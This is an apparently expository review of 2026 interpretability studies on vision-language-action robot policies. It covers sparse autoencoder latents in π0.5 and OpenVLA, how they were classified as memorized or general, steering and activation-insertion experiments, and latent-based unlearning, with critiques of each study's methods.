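Policies that do well on LIBERO often fail when someone moves an object slightly, which suggests that they memorize episodes. Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, looked for signs of this in the latents of π0.5 and OpenVLA. They call a latent general if it responds to the same kind of event in many episodes, and memorized if it is tied to a particular episode or scene. They labelled 30 latents by hand for each of two data sets, LIBERO and DROID, a varied collection of real robot recordings, and trained a classifier on each set of labels. For LIBERO, it is

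$$P(\text{general})=\sigma(-4.20+1.89\,o+1.80\,c+0.52\,a-0.36\,\ell),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $c$ is the share of episodes in which the latent is active. In those episodes, $o$ is the average number of times it switches on, $a$ its average peak strength, and $\ell$ the average fraction of the episode that each activation lasts. By this measure, 98.4% of π0.5's latents in one backbone layer were memorized after training on LIBERO, and 94.9% after training on DROID.

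The classifier got all 30 LIBERO labels right in cross-validation, but this is partly circular because the labellers looked at some of the same statistics when choosing labels. They also left out ambiguous latents. The accuracy shows that the classifier reproduces the labellers' rule, but it doesn't show whether that rule separates memorized latents from general ones.

A latent that switches on exactly once in every episode, for a tenth of the episode, with a peak of 0.3, has a 40% probability of being general under the LIBERO formula. It therefore counts as memorized even though it is active in every episode. The DROID formula has different weights and gives the same latent 79%, so some of the difference between the two data sets may come from the classifiers. Swann and colleagues acknowledge that some latents fit neither category. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) reuses their four statistics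 and divides the general latents into those that react to the current situation and those that predict what comes next.

Ahmed and colleagues dispute the conclusion that most latents are memorized. They point out that Swann and colleagues averaged all tokens at each step before training, and that nobody tested the names on new episodes. But both results could be true, because a dictionary of thousands of latents can contain many general ones and still consist mostly of narrow ones.

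The steering experiments are better evidence for individual latents. Swann and colleagues added the direction of a latent that is normally active when the gripper is above an object, just before a grasp. On three tasks, the robot hovered over the object instead of picking it up. When they added the direction of a latent associated with carrying, the robot skipped the grasp and went straight to the destination. Many other latents with clear patterns of activity had weak or unpredictable effects.

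### Objects, places and retraining

Steering may not reveal whether a latent represents an object or the place where the object usually is. Grant and colleagues tried to distinguish the two by recording π0.5's activations during one task and inserting them while the robot did another. The robot followed the path of the recorded task in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes, even though the scene was different. In a test with a physical arm, they moved the object 10–15 cm after the recording. In all 50 trials, the arm opened its gripper at the old position, sometimes after picking up the wrong block or nothing at all. Without the inserted activations, or with a random direction in their place, the arm never switched to the recorded task.

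Grant and colleagues conclude that the policy binds its movements to absolute positions. But in the simulated test they overwrote the last two of the action expert's 18 layers at every step, so the current scene could hardly influence the movement. The test shows that these two layers contain a specific path. Earlier layers might still represent the object and calculate a new path when it moves. Inserting activations only into earlier layers, with the object in several places, would better test what those layers represent.

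Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models*, used latents to change a policy permanently. They studied failures in which the robot acts as if it had grasped an object when it hasn't. They found five latents, each in a particular region of the image, that were more active in these failures, and five that were more active in successes. They then retrained the policy to suppress the first group and strengthen the second. OpenVLA's success rate rose from 26% to 58%, and π0.5's from 42% to 54%.

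The choice of latents made a difference. When Lee and colleagues selected them without regard to image region, the average success rate across the two policies was 43%, compared with 56% for the full method and 34% before retraining. However, they don't report a control that retrains the policy in the same way with randomly chosen latents, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the ten selected latents and how much from further training on successful and failed rollouts.
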